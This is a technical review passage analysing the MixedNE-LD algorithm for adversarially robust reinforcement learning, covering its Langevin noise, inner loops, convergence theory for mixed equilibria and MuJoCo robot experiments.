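No computer can store these distributions for a neural network, so Hsieh and colleagues turn the method into a sampling procedure. They replace each expected payoff with an average over sampled opponents and batches of data, then run SGLD on the summed payoffs to draw new samples. The samples from each round help define the payoffs for later rounds. The procedure draws from the final average by picking a round at random and returning its samples.

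This version follows the theory closely, but it has to store every earlier sample and compute new gradients against all of them. The total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, a player computes gradients against about 500,000 batches of opponents, compared with 1,000 if it used only the latest batch each round.

This cost is why Hsieh and colleagues reduce each distribution to its mean, which they estimate with a running average of the sampler's parameters. They call this a heuristic and do not extend their convergence proof to it. The resulting algorithm, Mirror-GAN, is the template for MixedNE-LD, the algorithm of Kamalaruban and colleagues. It differs from the exact method in four ways:

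| Exact mirror descent | Practical algorithm |
|---|---|
| Responds to the opponent's whole distribution | Responds to one list of parameters |
| Adds up payoffs from all earlier rounds | Uses the payoff against the latest opponent |
| Computes the new distribution exactly | Takes a limited number of Langevin steps |
| Returns the average distribution over all rounds | Returns the last list of parameters |

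The first replacement, which substitutes the mean for a mixed strategy, can remove the gradient that keeps the adversary at equilibrium. In the polynomial game f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω, one equilibrium has the agent choosing θ = −2 or θ = 2 with equal probability while the adversary plays ω = 0. The expected payoff against this mixed strategy is 4ω², so the adversary does worse if it moves away from 0, and its gradient brings it back. The mean of the mixed strategy is θ = 0, against which the payoff is zero for every ω, so the adversary has no gradient.

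The sampler also uses only the latest opponent. If it runs long enough, its samples no longer depend on where it started, so they reflect a noisy best response to the current opponent rather than the accumulated payoffs. In matching pennies, two players that each respond to the other's latest choice cycle indefinitely. Earlier rounds retain some influence only through short inner loops and partial updates.

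The evidence for the heuristic is empirical and comes from a different problem. Hsieh and colleagues trained pairs of networks to generate data, including points from 25 clusters and photographs of bedrooms. On the clusters, Mirror-GAN reproduced the spread of the points better than Adam. On the photographs, it still produced reasonable images after 100,000 iterations, by which point Adam's output had degenerated into noise. They judged the results by eye because they considered the available numerical scores unreliable.

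### MixedNE-LD line by line

Kamalaruban and colleagues apply the same algorithm to the return J(θ, ω). At the start of outer update t, the agent has parameters θ_t and the adversary has ω_t. The algorithm makes two copies of each: a working copy, which will take Langevin steps, and a running average. It then repeats the following inner loop K_t times:

1. The agent's working copy takes a Langevin step up the gradient of J, with the adversary frozen at ω_t.
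2. The adversary's working copy takes a Langevin step down the gradient of J, with the agent frozen at θ_t.
3. Each running average moves part of the way towards its working copy: new average = (1 − β) × old average + β × working copy.

When the inner loop ends, the players themselves move part of the way towards their averages:

θ_{t+1} = (1 − β) θ_t + β θ̄_t
ω_{t+1} = (1 − β) ω_t + β ω̄_t.

The constant β, between 0 and 1, is the damping factor. Throughout the inner loop, the working copies respond to the positions that both players held when the loop began, not to each other.

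With a single inner step, averaging and damping together move the parameters by β² times the Langevin step. The robot experiments use β = 0.9, so the parameters move by 81 per cent of the step. The effective temperature also falls to 81 per cent of its nominal value, because the scaled noise is weaker than the noise in a normal Langevin step of that smaller size.

With more inner steps, β = 0.9 gives the latest working copy 90 per cent of the weight in the average and the one before it 9 per cent. The average is therefore close to a single noisy sample, which estimates the mean of a wide distribution poorly. A smaller β would average over more samples but would also slow the players down.

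After the last outer update, the algorithm returns θ_T and ω_T. For robot control, θ_T defines one deterministic policy. This fits Kamalaruban and colleagues' aim of steadier training rather than a better solution concept, but the trained agent does not have the guarantee of a mixed equilibrium. Saving several policies from late in training and drawing one for each episode would be closer to the original objective.

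### Adding a critic

J has no formula for a simulated robot, so Kamalaruban and colleagues combine the inner loop with the DDPG method that Tessler and colleagues used for the NR-MDP.

To collect data, each policy network outputs an action, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to both actions. This exploration noise is separate from the Langevin noise, which changes the network parameters. The environment executes the blended action, and the algorithm stores the state, blended action, reward and next state in a buffer of up to a million transitions.

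At each inner step, the algorithm then draws 128 stored transitions at random. It updates the critic with one Adam step towards the critic's NR-MDP target, which it computes with slowly changing copies of all three networks. Both players take their Langevin steps using policy gradients from the updated critic. A longer inner loop therefore gives both the critic and the players more training.

Kamalaruban and colleagues use RMSProp to scale the noise as well as the gradients. For each weight, the algorithm keeps a running average m of the squared gradient and computes c = √m, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It divides the gradient by c and the noise by √c:

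θ ← θ + η g/c + √(2η) ε ξ/√c.

If c were fixed, the different powers would affect only the speed of sampling, not the sampled distribution. Because c changes with the gradients during training, the usual guarantee no longer applies exactly. A weight whose gradients are typically 100 times as large as another's takes gradient steps of similar size but with a tenth of the noise.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also tried the inner loop with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics and updates the policies less often. They tested it with a plain policy-gradient method as well, on a small artificial task.

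They also propose a version with no adversary and only one inner step, which they prefer in practice because it takes much less computation than the full algorithm. This version amounts to ordinary DDPG with Langevin noise on the policy's parameters. Its idealised target is a distribution proportional to exp(J(θ)/ε²), where J(θ) is the ordinary return. Since it has no second player, any robustness it shows cannot come from solving the two-player game.

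### How strong is the escape result?

The theoretical case for the noise rests on the second half of Theorem 1 in Kamalaruban et al. The theorem assumes that the players start anywhere on the curve θω = 0.5, where gradient methods stall in the polynomial game. It also assumes a noise level of 1, one inner step per update and no damping.

The gradients are zero on the curve, so the first update consists only of noise. This moves the players off the curve, and they have non-zero gradients in the second update. Write D = 2θ₂ω₂ − 1 for twice the distance of the product from 0.5 after the first update. Ignoring fresh noise, which averages out, the second update gives

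θ₃ = θ₂ + ηω₂D
ω₃ = ω₂ − ηθ₂D.

Multiplying these together gives θ₂ω₂ + η(ω₂² − θ₂²)D − η²θ₂ω₂D². The first term averages 0.5, and the second averages zero. The last term remains because the two players' gradient steps have opposite effects on the product, and its average value gives the theorem's formula:

expected θ₃ω₃ = 0.5 − 4η²[η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 14η²].

The formula is correct, although an intermediate line of the published proof drops a factor of 2. With η = 0.1 and θ₁² + ω₁² = 1, the expected product falls by 0.0096 in two updates.

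Over the same two updates, the product falls slightly on average, but the noise makes the expected squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0), θ² + ω², grow from 1 to more than 1.8. Kamalaruban and colleagues are therefore wrong to interpret the smaller product as a smaller expected distance from the equilibrium.

The noise level in the theorem is also 100 times the level in the polynomial plots. For a general noise level ε, the same calculation gives an expected fall of

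4η³ε²(θ₁² + ω₁² + 14ηε²).

| Noise level ε | Expected fall in θω over two updates | Typical random change in θω after the first update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000004 | 0.0045 |

These values are for η = 0.1 and θ₁² + ω₁² = 1. At the plotted noise level, the expected fall over two updates is about 4 in ten million, roughly 11,000 times smaller than the typical random change. This is too small to explain a visible escape. Where |θ| is larger than |ω|, the players' combined gradients also pull small deviations back to the curve, so the theorem does not show that the players stay away from it.

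### What the inner loop contributes

The algorithm used for the plots differs from the one in the theorem. It uses a noise level of 0.01, a damping factor of 0.5 and 50 inner steps per update. Freezing the opponent for those 50 steps has a large effect near the curve.

Near the point θ = ω = 0.707, with ω frozen, the agent's gradient is θ − 0.707, so it points away from the curve on both sides. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies the agent's deviation by 1.1, and 50 steps multiply it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The adversary is at a minimum of its own objective, so each step multiplies its deviation by 0.9, and after 50 steps the deviation has nearly disappeared.

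Each noise term at this level is only about 0.0045, but later steps amplify the earlier noise. Without the limits on θ, the typical deviation after 50 steps would be about 1.15. Averaging and damping reduce this, but the agent still moves by roughly half a unit in a single outer update. The theorem doesn't include this amplification because it uses one inner step, so the agent never takes several gradient steps against a fixed adversary.

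Freezing the opponent also changes which parts of the curve attract the players. Under gradient descent-ascent, the half where |θ| is larger than |ω| attracts them. With these 50-step loops, the curve repels them wherever |θ| is below about 1.87, even without noise. At (1.37, 0.37), where gradient descent-ascent from (1, 1) stops, each outer update multiplies a small deviation of θω from 0.5 by about 1.8.

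However, the inner loop alone is not enough for a run that starts at (1, 1). Without noise, the players move to (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.54), and approach (2, 0.25). That point is also on the curve, at the limit of the agent's range, and the agent's payoff there is still −0.25. Noise has to move the agent away from this end of the curve. In the plots of Kamalaruban and colleagues, the full algorithm stays near the curve for a few iterations and then leaves. The calculation suggests that noise causes a small initial deviation, which the inner loop then amplifies.

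The same mechanism works in the sign-reversed game, where the adversary is the one stuck at its worst point. There, the adversary's deviations grow while the agent's shrink. This is an advantage over giving one player a higher learning rate, which helps in one game and hurts in the other.

But the inner loop also amplifies deviations from the equilibrium. Near (0, 0), the payoff is close to −θω, and 50 steps against a frozen opponent act like one very large gradient step. With the plotted settings, each outer update multiplies θ² + ω² by about seven. This happens even without noise, so the length of the inner loop prevents the players from settling at (0, 0).

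A third polynomial, f(θ, ω) = θ²ω², shows the effect of the noise when gradient methods don't get stuck. Every point with ω = 0 is an equilibrium, and gradient methods reach one from almost any start. The noise keeps MixedNE-LD moving along this line of equilibria. Kamalaruban and colleagues see this exploration as a benefit, but expect their algorithm to do slightly worse than gradient methods on problems with few suboptimal stationary points.

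### Noise that fades before the inner loop grows

The robot experiments use neither the theorem's settings nor those of the plots:

| Setting | Escape theorem | Polynomial plots | Robot training with DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | Any | 0.1 | 0.0001, with RMSProp scaling |
| Noise level ε | 1 | 0.01 | Starts between 0.00001 and 0.01, then decays |
| Inner steps | 1 | 50 | Starts at 1, rises to 15 |
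| Damping factor β | 1 (no damping) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At outer update t, the noise level and the number of inner steps are

ε_t = ε₀ (1 − 0.00005)^t
K_t = the smaller of 15 and (1 + 0.00001)^t, rounded down.

The noise halves about every 13,900 updates. The inner loop has one step until about update 69,300, when it first reaches two. By then, the noise has fallen to about 1/32 of its initial level, and the temperature, which depends on the square of the noise level, has fallen to about 1/1,000.

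| Outer update | Inner steps | Noise relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13,900 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 69,300 | 2 | 1/32 |
| 161,000 | 5 | 1/3,100 |
| 270,800 | 15 | 1/760,000 |

The added noise and long inner loops, which work together in the polynomial plots, therefore hardly overlap in robot training. Early on, the noise is strongest, but there is only one inner step, so the opponent is frozen no longer than in ordinary simultaneous training. Later, the inner loops are long but run with almost no added noise. Errors from the random batches can still cause small deviations that these loops amplify.

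The fading noise also changes what the algorithm computes. At a fixed noise level, Langevin steps sample from a spread-out distribution. As the noise goes to zero, the distribution narrows around policies with high returns, as in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that starts with large random moves and gradually reduces them. Late in training, MixedNE-LD is therefore close to a damped gradient method with a frozen opponent. This is suitable for returning a single policy, but not for sampling from a mixed equilibrium.

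Kamalaruban and colleagues chose the initial noise level separately for each task from four values. With α = 0.1, the best value was 0.01 for the walker and Half-Cheetah, a running robot, but only 0.00001 for the swimmer. None of the four values was zero, so the search cannot show whether the noise helped at all. Testing that would require running the same inner loop, averaging and damping with the noise switched off.

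Because of its long inner loops, MixedNE-LD also uses more computation than the gradient descent-ascent baseline it is compared with. If training makes one outer update per environment step for 500,000 steps, MixedNE-LD takes about 4.7 million inner steps, while the baseline takes 500,000. Both methods use the same amount of experience, but MixedNE-LD updates its policies and critic about nine times as often.

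### Noise scaled by gradient variation

Panda and colleagues use a different noise rule to train the drone policy from which their later curriculum starts. They keep the running averages and damping of MixedNE-LD but adopt an adaptive form of SGLD that Bhardwaj proposed in 2019. For each parameter, the algorithm tracks the gradient's running mean μ and its variance C around that mean. It draws ζ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance C, then updates the agent by

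θ ← θ + η(g + ψζ),

where g is the current gradient and ψ sets the strength of the noise. The adversary moves in the opposite direction along its own gradient.

Panda and colleagues motivate this as scaling the noise by curvature. The variance of the gradient measures curvature for some statistical models, but not generally for an expected return. The rule directly measures how much the gradient varies between updates.

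The rule also gives more noise to weights with larger gradients, whereas RMSProp scaling gives them less. If one weight's gradient is typically 100 times as large and as variable as another's, that weight gets a tenth as much noise as the other under the rule of Kamalaruban and colleagues, but 100 times as much under the rule of Panda and colleagues. Panda and colleagues argue that this extra noise helps the policies escape saddle points and explore.

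Because ζ has mean μ, adding it pushes the parameters, on average, further in the direction of recent gradients, much as momentum does. The random part of ζ resembles the error from estimating gradients on small batches. If most of the variance C comes from that error and ψ = 1, the rule roughly doubles the variance of the gradient estimate, as halving the batch size would.

The noise is multiplied by η instead of √(2η), so the temperature is no longer a separate setting. For a single parameter, the random part corresponds to a temperature of about ηψ²C/2. The temperature falls when the step size is reduced, and it changes whenever the gradient's variance changes. The updates therefore don't sample from exp(U(θ)/τ) at any fixed τ.

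This matters most at the points the noise is supposed to help the players leave. Suppose exact gradient steps bring both players to rest on the curve θω = 0.5. Their gradients approach zero, and so do the running mean and variance and the added noise. Standard Langevin steps would keep moving the players. In drone training, random batches of 128 transitions make the gradient estimates vary, so some noise always remains. However, its size depends on the quality of the estimates, not on whether the players are stuck.

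Panda and colleagues also add noise to the critic's updates, whereas Kamalaruban and colleagues train the critic with Adam alone. The mixed objective does not justify adding noise to the critic, because the critic is not a player in the game and both policies rely on its estimates for their gradients.

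## What has been proved about reaching the equilibrium

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove theorems about MixedNE-LD only for small polynomial games, and none shows that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium. Convergence proofs for related methods assume either that the players can handle far more than one policy at a time, or that a policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. A neural-network agent trained with MixedNE-LD meets neither condition.

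### Updating whole distributions

The best rates are for players that can store and update an entire distribution over policies. Hsieh and colleagues proved such rates for two methods, mirror descent and mirror-prox. Mirror descent reweights each player's distribution exponentially. Mirror-prox does this twice per round, much as extragradient takes two gradient steps. The first reweighting gives each player a trial distribution, and the second makes the real update using the payoffs against the opponent's trial distribution.

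After T rounds, the error is at most a constant times the value in this table:

| Method | Exact payoffs | Unbiased random estimates of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Mirror-prox | 1/T | 1/√T |

Mirror descent needs 10,000 times as many rounds to cut the error to a hundredth of its value, while mirror-prox with exact payoffs needs 100 times as many. Random errors in the payoffs remove this advantage. All four rates apply to the average of the distributions over all rounds, and the latest distribution may still be cycling.

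The theorem assumes bounded payoffs, which holds for any agent with bounded rewards and discounted returns. Its constant depends on the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distribution. This is infinite if the equilibrium puts all its probability on a few points and the starting distribution is spread out, as in the squared-reward game, where the agent should choose −1 or 1 with equal probability. If J has bounded slopes, a player can make the relative entropy finite by spreading each point's probability over a small region around it, and lose little payoff. The error of mirror descent then shrinks like √(d log T / T) for d parameters, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

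The main obstacle is the computation within each round, because an exact update requires the payoff of every policy. With only 20 weights and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ policies, and a policy network has thousands of weights.

MixedNE-LD avoids this work, but the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem allows for errors in the payoffs only if they average to zero, and replacing the opponent's distribution with its mean causes a systematic error. MixedNE-LD also returns its last parameters instead of an average over rounds. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues say such practical versions lack a proof because a sampling loop nested inside another loop is hard to analyse.

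### Many copies with noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give each player n copies of its policy. Each copy takes Langevin steps on its average payoff against all the opponent's copies. As n grows, the copies behave more like a continuous distribution that follows a deterministic equation, known as the mean-field limit.

If the two distributions in this limit settle down, they provably settle at the unique equilibrium of the entropy-regularised game, but this result does not show that they settle. Earlier results on similar equations would guarantee convergence only if the temperature is at least roughly the steepest slope of the payoff, which is 1.8 in the squared-reward game with α = 0.1. In that game, even at temperature 1, the regularised equilibrium guarantees the agent less than a fixed action does.

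According to Seo and colleagues, the usual bounds on the gap between the copies and the mean-field limit grow exponentially with time. Keeping such a bound equally tight for twice as long would require squaring the number of copies.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also proved a theorem that needs no temperature, for copies that move without noise and carry adjustable weights. The time-averaged distributions reach any desired exploitability ε in the original game if the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space and the copies move slowly enough compared with the reweighting. Making ε ten times smaller requires making the relative speed of movement more than 100 times smaller. The proof thus treats movement as a small disturbance to mirror descent, although much faster movement did better in their experiments. A finite set of initial copies can also work, but the number required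 grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Letting one player move faster

Two players who learn at the same speed may keep reacting to each other indefinitely without settling. Ma and Ying (2022), in *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games*, prevent this by keeping one player at its regularised best response throughout. If that player is the adversary, the agent faces a single-player problem of maximising the regularised payoff after the adversary has responded. This objective is concave in the agent's distribution because it is a minimum of concave functions of that distribution. Noisy gradient steps on the distribution climb towards the objective's only maximum, which is the equilibrium.

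Lu (2022) proved in *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* that the dynamics converge globally when one player is faster by a large enough finite factor, so a perfect best response is not necessary. The proof assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that Langevin sampling against a fixed opponent converges exponentially. This inequality holds for smooth payoffs on a torus, a bounded space whose edges wrap around. But it guarantees only that the convergence rate of the sampling is positive, and at low temperatures that rate can be far too small to be useful.

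Averaging over time is another way to stop the players from chasing each other. In symmetric mean-field Langevin dynamics, the subject of a 2024 paper by Kim and co-authors, each player follows an average of its gradients against past opponents, whereas players in MixedNE-LD react only to the latest opponent. Seo and colleagues list the paper among several convergence results for modified dynamics.

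### How long noise takes to cross a barrier

A payoff with two peaks shows why sampling slows down so much. Let

U(θ) = θ²/2 − θ⁴/12.

The peaks are at θ = ±√3 (about ±1.73), and the valley between them, at θ = 0, is 0.75 lower. At temperature τ, a Langevin sampler's long-run density at the bottom of the valley is e^(−0.75/τ) times its density at a peak. The sampler must pass through the bottom to get from one peak to the other, so crossings become rare by the same factor. The gradient pulls the sampler back after every small random move, so crossing takes an unlikely run of moves in the same direction.

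For low temperatures, the standard Eyring-Kramers formula gives an average crossing time of about 4.4 × e^(0.75/τ). With a step size of 0.01, this corresponds to the following numbers of steps:

| Temperature τ | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 800,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 billion |
| 0.025 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Halving the temperature τ squares the exponential factor. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues cite the general version of this result, which is that the convergence rate falls exponentially as 1/τ rises when a player faces a fixed opponent and a payoff with several peaks.

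More parameters make the problem worse because they require a lower temperature τ to limit the average return lost to the entropy term. Near a quadratic peak, that loss is dτ/2 for d parameters. If the designer tolerates a loss equal to the height of the barrier, τ can be at most twice that height divided by d. At that temperature, the exponential factor in the crossing time is e^(d/2), which is about 22,000 for 20 parameters and 5 × 10²¹ for 100. This assumes that the barrier height does not change with d, but a network with more weights may have lower passes between its good policies, and the lowest pass determines the crossing time.

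Kamalaruban and colleagues used temperatures of at most 0.0001 for their robots. At that temperature, the time needed to cross a barrier of 0.01 points of return is proportional to e^100, and even that barrier is tiny compared with the thousands of points that good policies for simulated walking robots earn. The Langevin noise therefore cannot have moved the policies across any substantial barrier. It could still help them leave a flat region or an unstable point, where there is no barrier to cross.

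Starting at a high temperature and lowering it helps only if the cooling is very slow. For the dynamics to keep crossing a barrier of height h indefinitely, the temperature at time t must stay above roughly h/log t. With h = 0.75, this bound is still 0.054 after a million units of time. The noise in MixedNE-LD fades much faster than this.

### Cycles between distributions

In 2024, Wang and Chizat asked whether noisy gradient dynamics on distributions always converge when both players learn at the same speed. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, showed that they do not. Their game combines two copies of the payoff with two peaks:

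J(θ, ω) = κθω + U(θ) − U(ω),

where κ sets the strength of the coupling between the players. By symmetry, both players' distributions have mean zero at the regularised equilibrium. The coupling term then averages out, so each player faces U alone and puts half its probability near each peak.

Suppose all the agent's copies start close together, and so do the adversary's. If the adversary's copies are at positive ω, they push the agent's copies towards positive θ. The agent's copies then push the adversary's towards negative ω, and so on. With strong coupling and a low temperature, the two groups circle the origin forever at a distance of about 2.

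The noise does not spread the copies out enough to cover both peaks. If a group's mean position is m, a small gap between a copy and the mean grows at rate 1 − m², which is positive near the valley and negative near the peaks. When the coupling is strong, m² averages about 2 over a full circle, so gaps shrink at an average rate of about 1. Balancing this against the noise gives a variance of roughly τ. At τ = 0.01, the copies typically stay within about 0.1 of their mean, whereas the equilibrium requires half of them near each of two peaks 3.5 apart.

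Seo and colleagues proved that if the players' distributions start close enough to the equilibrium, they converge to it exponentially fast. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N copies per player, the same convergence holds for a time exponential in N, up to an error that shrinks as a power of N. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, independently proved a similar result with a stricter measure of closeness. Under their measure, a finite set of copies is infinitely far from the equilibrium, but the region of guaranteed convergence is more explicit.

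Both proofs use the spectral gap at the equilibrium, which describes how quickly noise smooths out small deviations in each player's distribution. For U, this gap shrinks roughly like e^(−0.75/τ) as the temperature τ falls, because moving probability between the peaks requires crossing the valley. A proof based on the gap can therefore guarantee only a very slow rate when τ is low. *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) treats cases with no spectral gap, where stability is algebraic, meaning deviations decay like a power of time instead of exponentially.

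The remaining error also depends on the number of parameters, d. When d is greater than four, N random samples from a smooth distribution are typically at a Wasserstein distance of order N^(−1/d) from it, so halving the distance takes 2^d times as many copies. The effect on payoffs can be smaller than this suggests. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared 50 copies with 100 on their polynomial games, exploitability hardly changed. But MixedNE-LD has one copy per player, for which the bound is essentially uninformative, and no one knows whether an untrained network starts near the equilibrium. The theorems also assume that J is smooth, which may not be true when there is contact with the ground or an episode ends suddenly.

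### Gradient domination in tabular games

The parameters of a tabular policy are its probabilities for each action in each state. The expected return is generally not concave in these parameters, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. But against a fixed opponent, the policy satisfies gradient domination, meaning that its shortfall from the best possible return is at most a constant times the largest first-order improvement any permitted change offers. If no such improvement exists, the policy is globally optimal.

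This works because a policy that is not optimal must be choosing worse actions than it could in some state. Moving a little probability to a better action there raises the return at a rate proportional to how often the policy visits that state. If the policy never visits the state, the gradient there is zero, so an agent that never enters a corridor can't learn from the gradient how to act at the far end.

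The proofs therefore require the starting states to cover the states that relevant policies visit. The mismatch coefficient measures this coverage by dividing how often these policies visit each state by how often episodes start there, and taking the largest ratio. For example, if a policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where 0.1 per cent of episodes start, the ratio for that state is 100.

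Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) used gradient domination to analyse independent policy gradient in tabular zero-sum Markov games, where each player follows its own gradient without seeing the other's actions. They proved convergence to a min-max solution, on average over training, if one player learns much more slowly than the other. Their analysis assumes that the game has a positive probability of ending at every state. A PR-MDP with finitely many states and actions is a game of the same type, although policy iteration already solves it when the dynamics are known.

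*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) extended this approach to discounted games in which an attacker partly controls another agent in the victim's environment. At each step, that agent follows the attacker's policy with a fixed probability and its original policy otherwise. This resembles the PR-MDP, except that in the PR-MDP the attacker replaces the victim's own actions.

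The analysis covers two training methods. In the first, the attacker computes a full best response before each gradient step of the victim. The victim's average worst-case return then comes within δ of the best possible after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ² times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the mismatch coefficient and 1/(1 − γ). In the second, the attacker also takes gradient steps, but with a much larger step size than the victim, and the number of rounds is still polynomial. Both methods return a policy drawn at random from the training run, and the theorem does not cover the final policy.

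Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the need for different speeds. When the agent and attacker learned at the same speed, neither gradient steps nor full best responses reached low exploitability, whether the updates were simultaneous or alternating. Exploitability came close to zero when the agent took gradient steps against an attacker that always best-responded. If the agent plays rock too often, such an attacker plays paper, and the agent's next step reduces the probability of rock. The agent may overshoot, but only by about the size of its step.

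### Why the polynomial game is different

In the polynomial game f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω, no ratio of learning speeds was enough to reach the equilibrium, and the agent got stuck even when the adversary always played an exact best response. This game differs in that the agent's payoff lacks gradient domination. For any fixed ω other than 0, f is an upward-opening parabola in θ, so the agent's gradient vanishes only where its payoff is lowest.

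Gradient domination does not guarantee convergence either when both players learn at the same speed. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) studied a close relative, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires each player's shortfall from its best response to be at most a constant times the square of its gradient. Mourrat constructed a smooth game on a square that satisfies this condition for both players and has a single stationary point, which is an equilibrium. Equal-speed gradient descent-ascent converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points, but from a region of other starting points it circles the equilibrium forever.

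| Gradient domination or PL condition for both players | Large enough speed difference | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Convergence to a global solution, under the theorems' other conditions |
| Yes | No | Endless cycles, as in Mourrat's game |
| No | Yes | Stalling at a poor point, as in the polynomial game |

Whether gradient domination holds depends on how the players' strategies are parameterized as well as on the game. Suppose the agent in the polynomial game chooses from only 41 values of θ between −2 and 2 and learns a probability for each, and the adversary does the same with ω. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's probabilities, so gradient domination holds and the tabular theorem applies. But applying this approach to a network with d weights would require 41^d probabilities.

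A policy network shares its weights across states, so a change that improves the action in one state can worsen it in another. These effects can cancel out, leaving a zero gradient at a poor policy, so the tabular theorems do not show that a faster adversary helps neural networks.

### Computational hardness

If each player in a zero-sum game has finitely many strategies, linear programming can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of strategies. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues mistakenly cite a hardness result for finite two-player games as a reason why mixed equilibria are hard to find here, but that result concerns games that are not zero-sum. Robust training is hard because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of weights.

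For an arbitrary smooth J, this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose the adversary has no effect, and the agent's return is zero except on a small bump somewhere in its parameter space. Finding an equilibrium then means finding the bump. With d parameters and a bump a tenth as wide as each parameter's range, there are about 10^d places to look, and the gradient is zero outside the bump. Any method that only evaluates returns and gradients, including Langevin sampling, may need a number of evaluations exponential in d. Searching for a mixed equilibrium does not help, because the agent's optimal distribution also puts all its probability on the bump.

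Even finding a local solution can be hard. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) proves that finding an approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by a small move of its own, is PPAD-complete. The result covers smooth functions that need not be concave for the maximiser or convex for the minimiser, with linear constraints on the parameters. It holds even for tolerances where such a point is guaranteed to exist. The problem is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game that is not zero-sum, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Finding a point where gradient descent-ascent approximately stops is also PPAD-complete.

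They also proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that any algorithm using only the function's values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. The number of queries is exponential in at least one of the number of parameters, the inverse of the tolerance, the maximum slope and the maximum curvature. By contrast, when a single player minimises a function, gradient descent needs only polynomially many queries to find an approximate local minimum in the same sense.

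Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely on a general-purpose equilibrium solver. But the proof uses constraints that make each player's allowed parameters depend on the other's. In robust training, the limits on the agent's weights normally do not depend on the adversary's, so the 2021 result does not settle that case. It also concerns the hardest functions of its class, so it does not rule out fast training on a particular robot. It does not conflict with the tabular guarantees either, because gradient domination excludes those hardest functions.

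## What the experiments show

No one has proved that MixedNE-LD reaches an equilibrium with neural networks, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Kamalaruban and colleagues report that simulated robots trained with it generally performed better under changes in mass and friction than robots trained with gradient methods. However, the researchers also got good results after removing the adversary, so the gain may not come from solving the game.

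### Eight simulated robots

The main study used eight MuJoCo tasks: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Swimmer, Ant, Humanoid, Reacher, and Inverted Pendulum. In every task, the agent and adversary played the NR-MDP with α = 0.1 and learned with DDPG. The study compared MixedNE-LD with two baselines, gradient descent-ascent with RMSProp scaling and Extra-Adam, which combines the trial step of extragradient with the adaptive step sizes of Adam.

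Each run lasted 500,000 time steps, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The policies and the critic each had two hidden layers of 64 units. For the main test, Kamalaruban and colleagues switched off the exploration noise and the adversary, then measured the agent's return at masses and frictions it had not encountered in training.

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that MixedNE-LD "clearly outperforms the robust and non-robust baselines". They show the returns only as curves and heat maps, and all ten tables in the paper list training settings, so they give no number for the average improvement. They also say little about individual tasks, apart from singling out the inverted pendulum as a success. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers noticed that MixedNE-LD seemed to do worse in some experiments and asked why. One possible reason is the added noise, which Kamalaruban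 and colleagues expected to slightly reduce performance on problems with few bad stationary points.

The heat maps in the appendix vary two conditions at once, such as mass and friction, or mass and the probability of a disturbance. The main text calls these disturbances adversarial, but the captions mention only a "noise probability". The code builds on that of Tessler and colleagues, whose similar test replaced the agent's action with a random one, so these disturbances were probably random too. The paper reports neither exploitability nor the return against a newly trained adversary. The results are therefore evidence about performance under changed masses and frictions, but they don't establish how close the players came to an equilibrium.

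### The pendulum, TD3 and SAC

Kamalaruban and colleagues present the inverted pendulum as a task that earlier optimisation methods could not handle. PR-MDP training failed on this task in 2019, perhaps because Tessler and colleagues had tuned it on a different robot. Kamalaruban and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task and used the NR-MDP, so their better result could come from the tuning or the change of model as well as from the Langevin steps.

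They repeated the comparison with TD3 at α = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A reviewer who had seen both sets of plots thought that TD3 earned far higher rewards than DDPG with every method, and that MixedNE-LD's advantage over the baselines looked somewhat smaller, though the margins were hard to judge by eye. Extra noise or extra updates may help weak learning algorithms more.

The TD3 version also outperformed soft actor-critic (SAC) on every task except the walker. SAC trains a single agent without an adversary, using a stochastic policy and rewarding the agent for keeping its actions random. The two methods differ in learning algorithm, adversary and parameter noise, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in performance. The paper's tables list no settings for SAC, so it is hard to tell how well SAC was tuned.

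### Training without an adversary

The study's most informative experiment tests the version with α = 0 and one inner step, which amounts to DDPG with Langevin noise. At α = 0, the gradient descent-ascent baseline is ordinary DDPG.

In the appendix, Kamalaruban and colleagues report a "significant improvement over both robust and non-robust baselines" for this version. In the introduction, they more cautiously describe its performance as comparable to or better than that of gradient methods trained on the robust objective. By either account, an agent trained without an adversary did at least about as well as agents trained against one.

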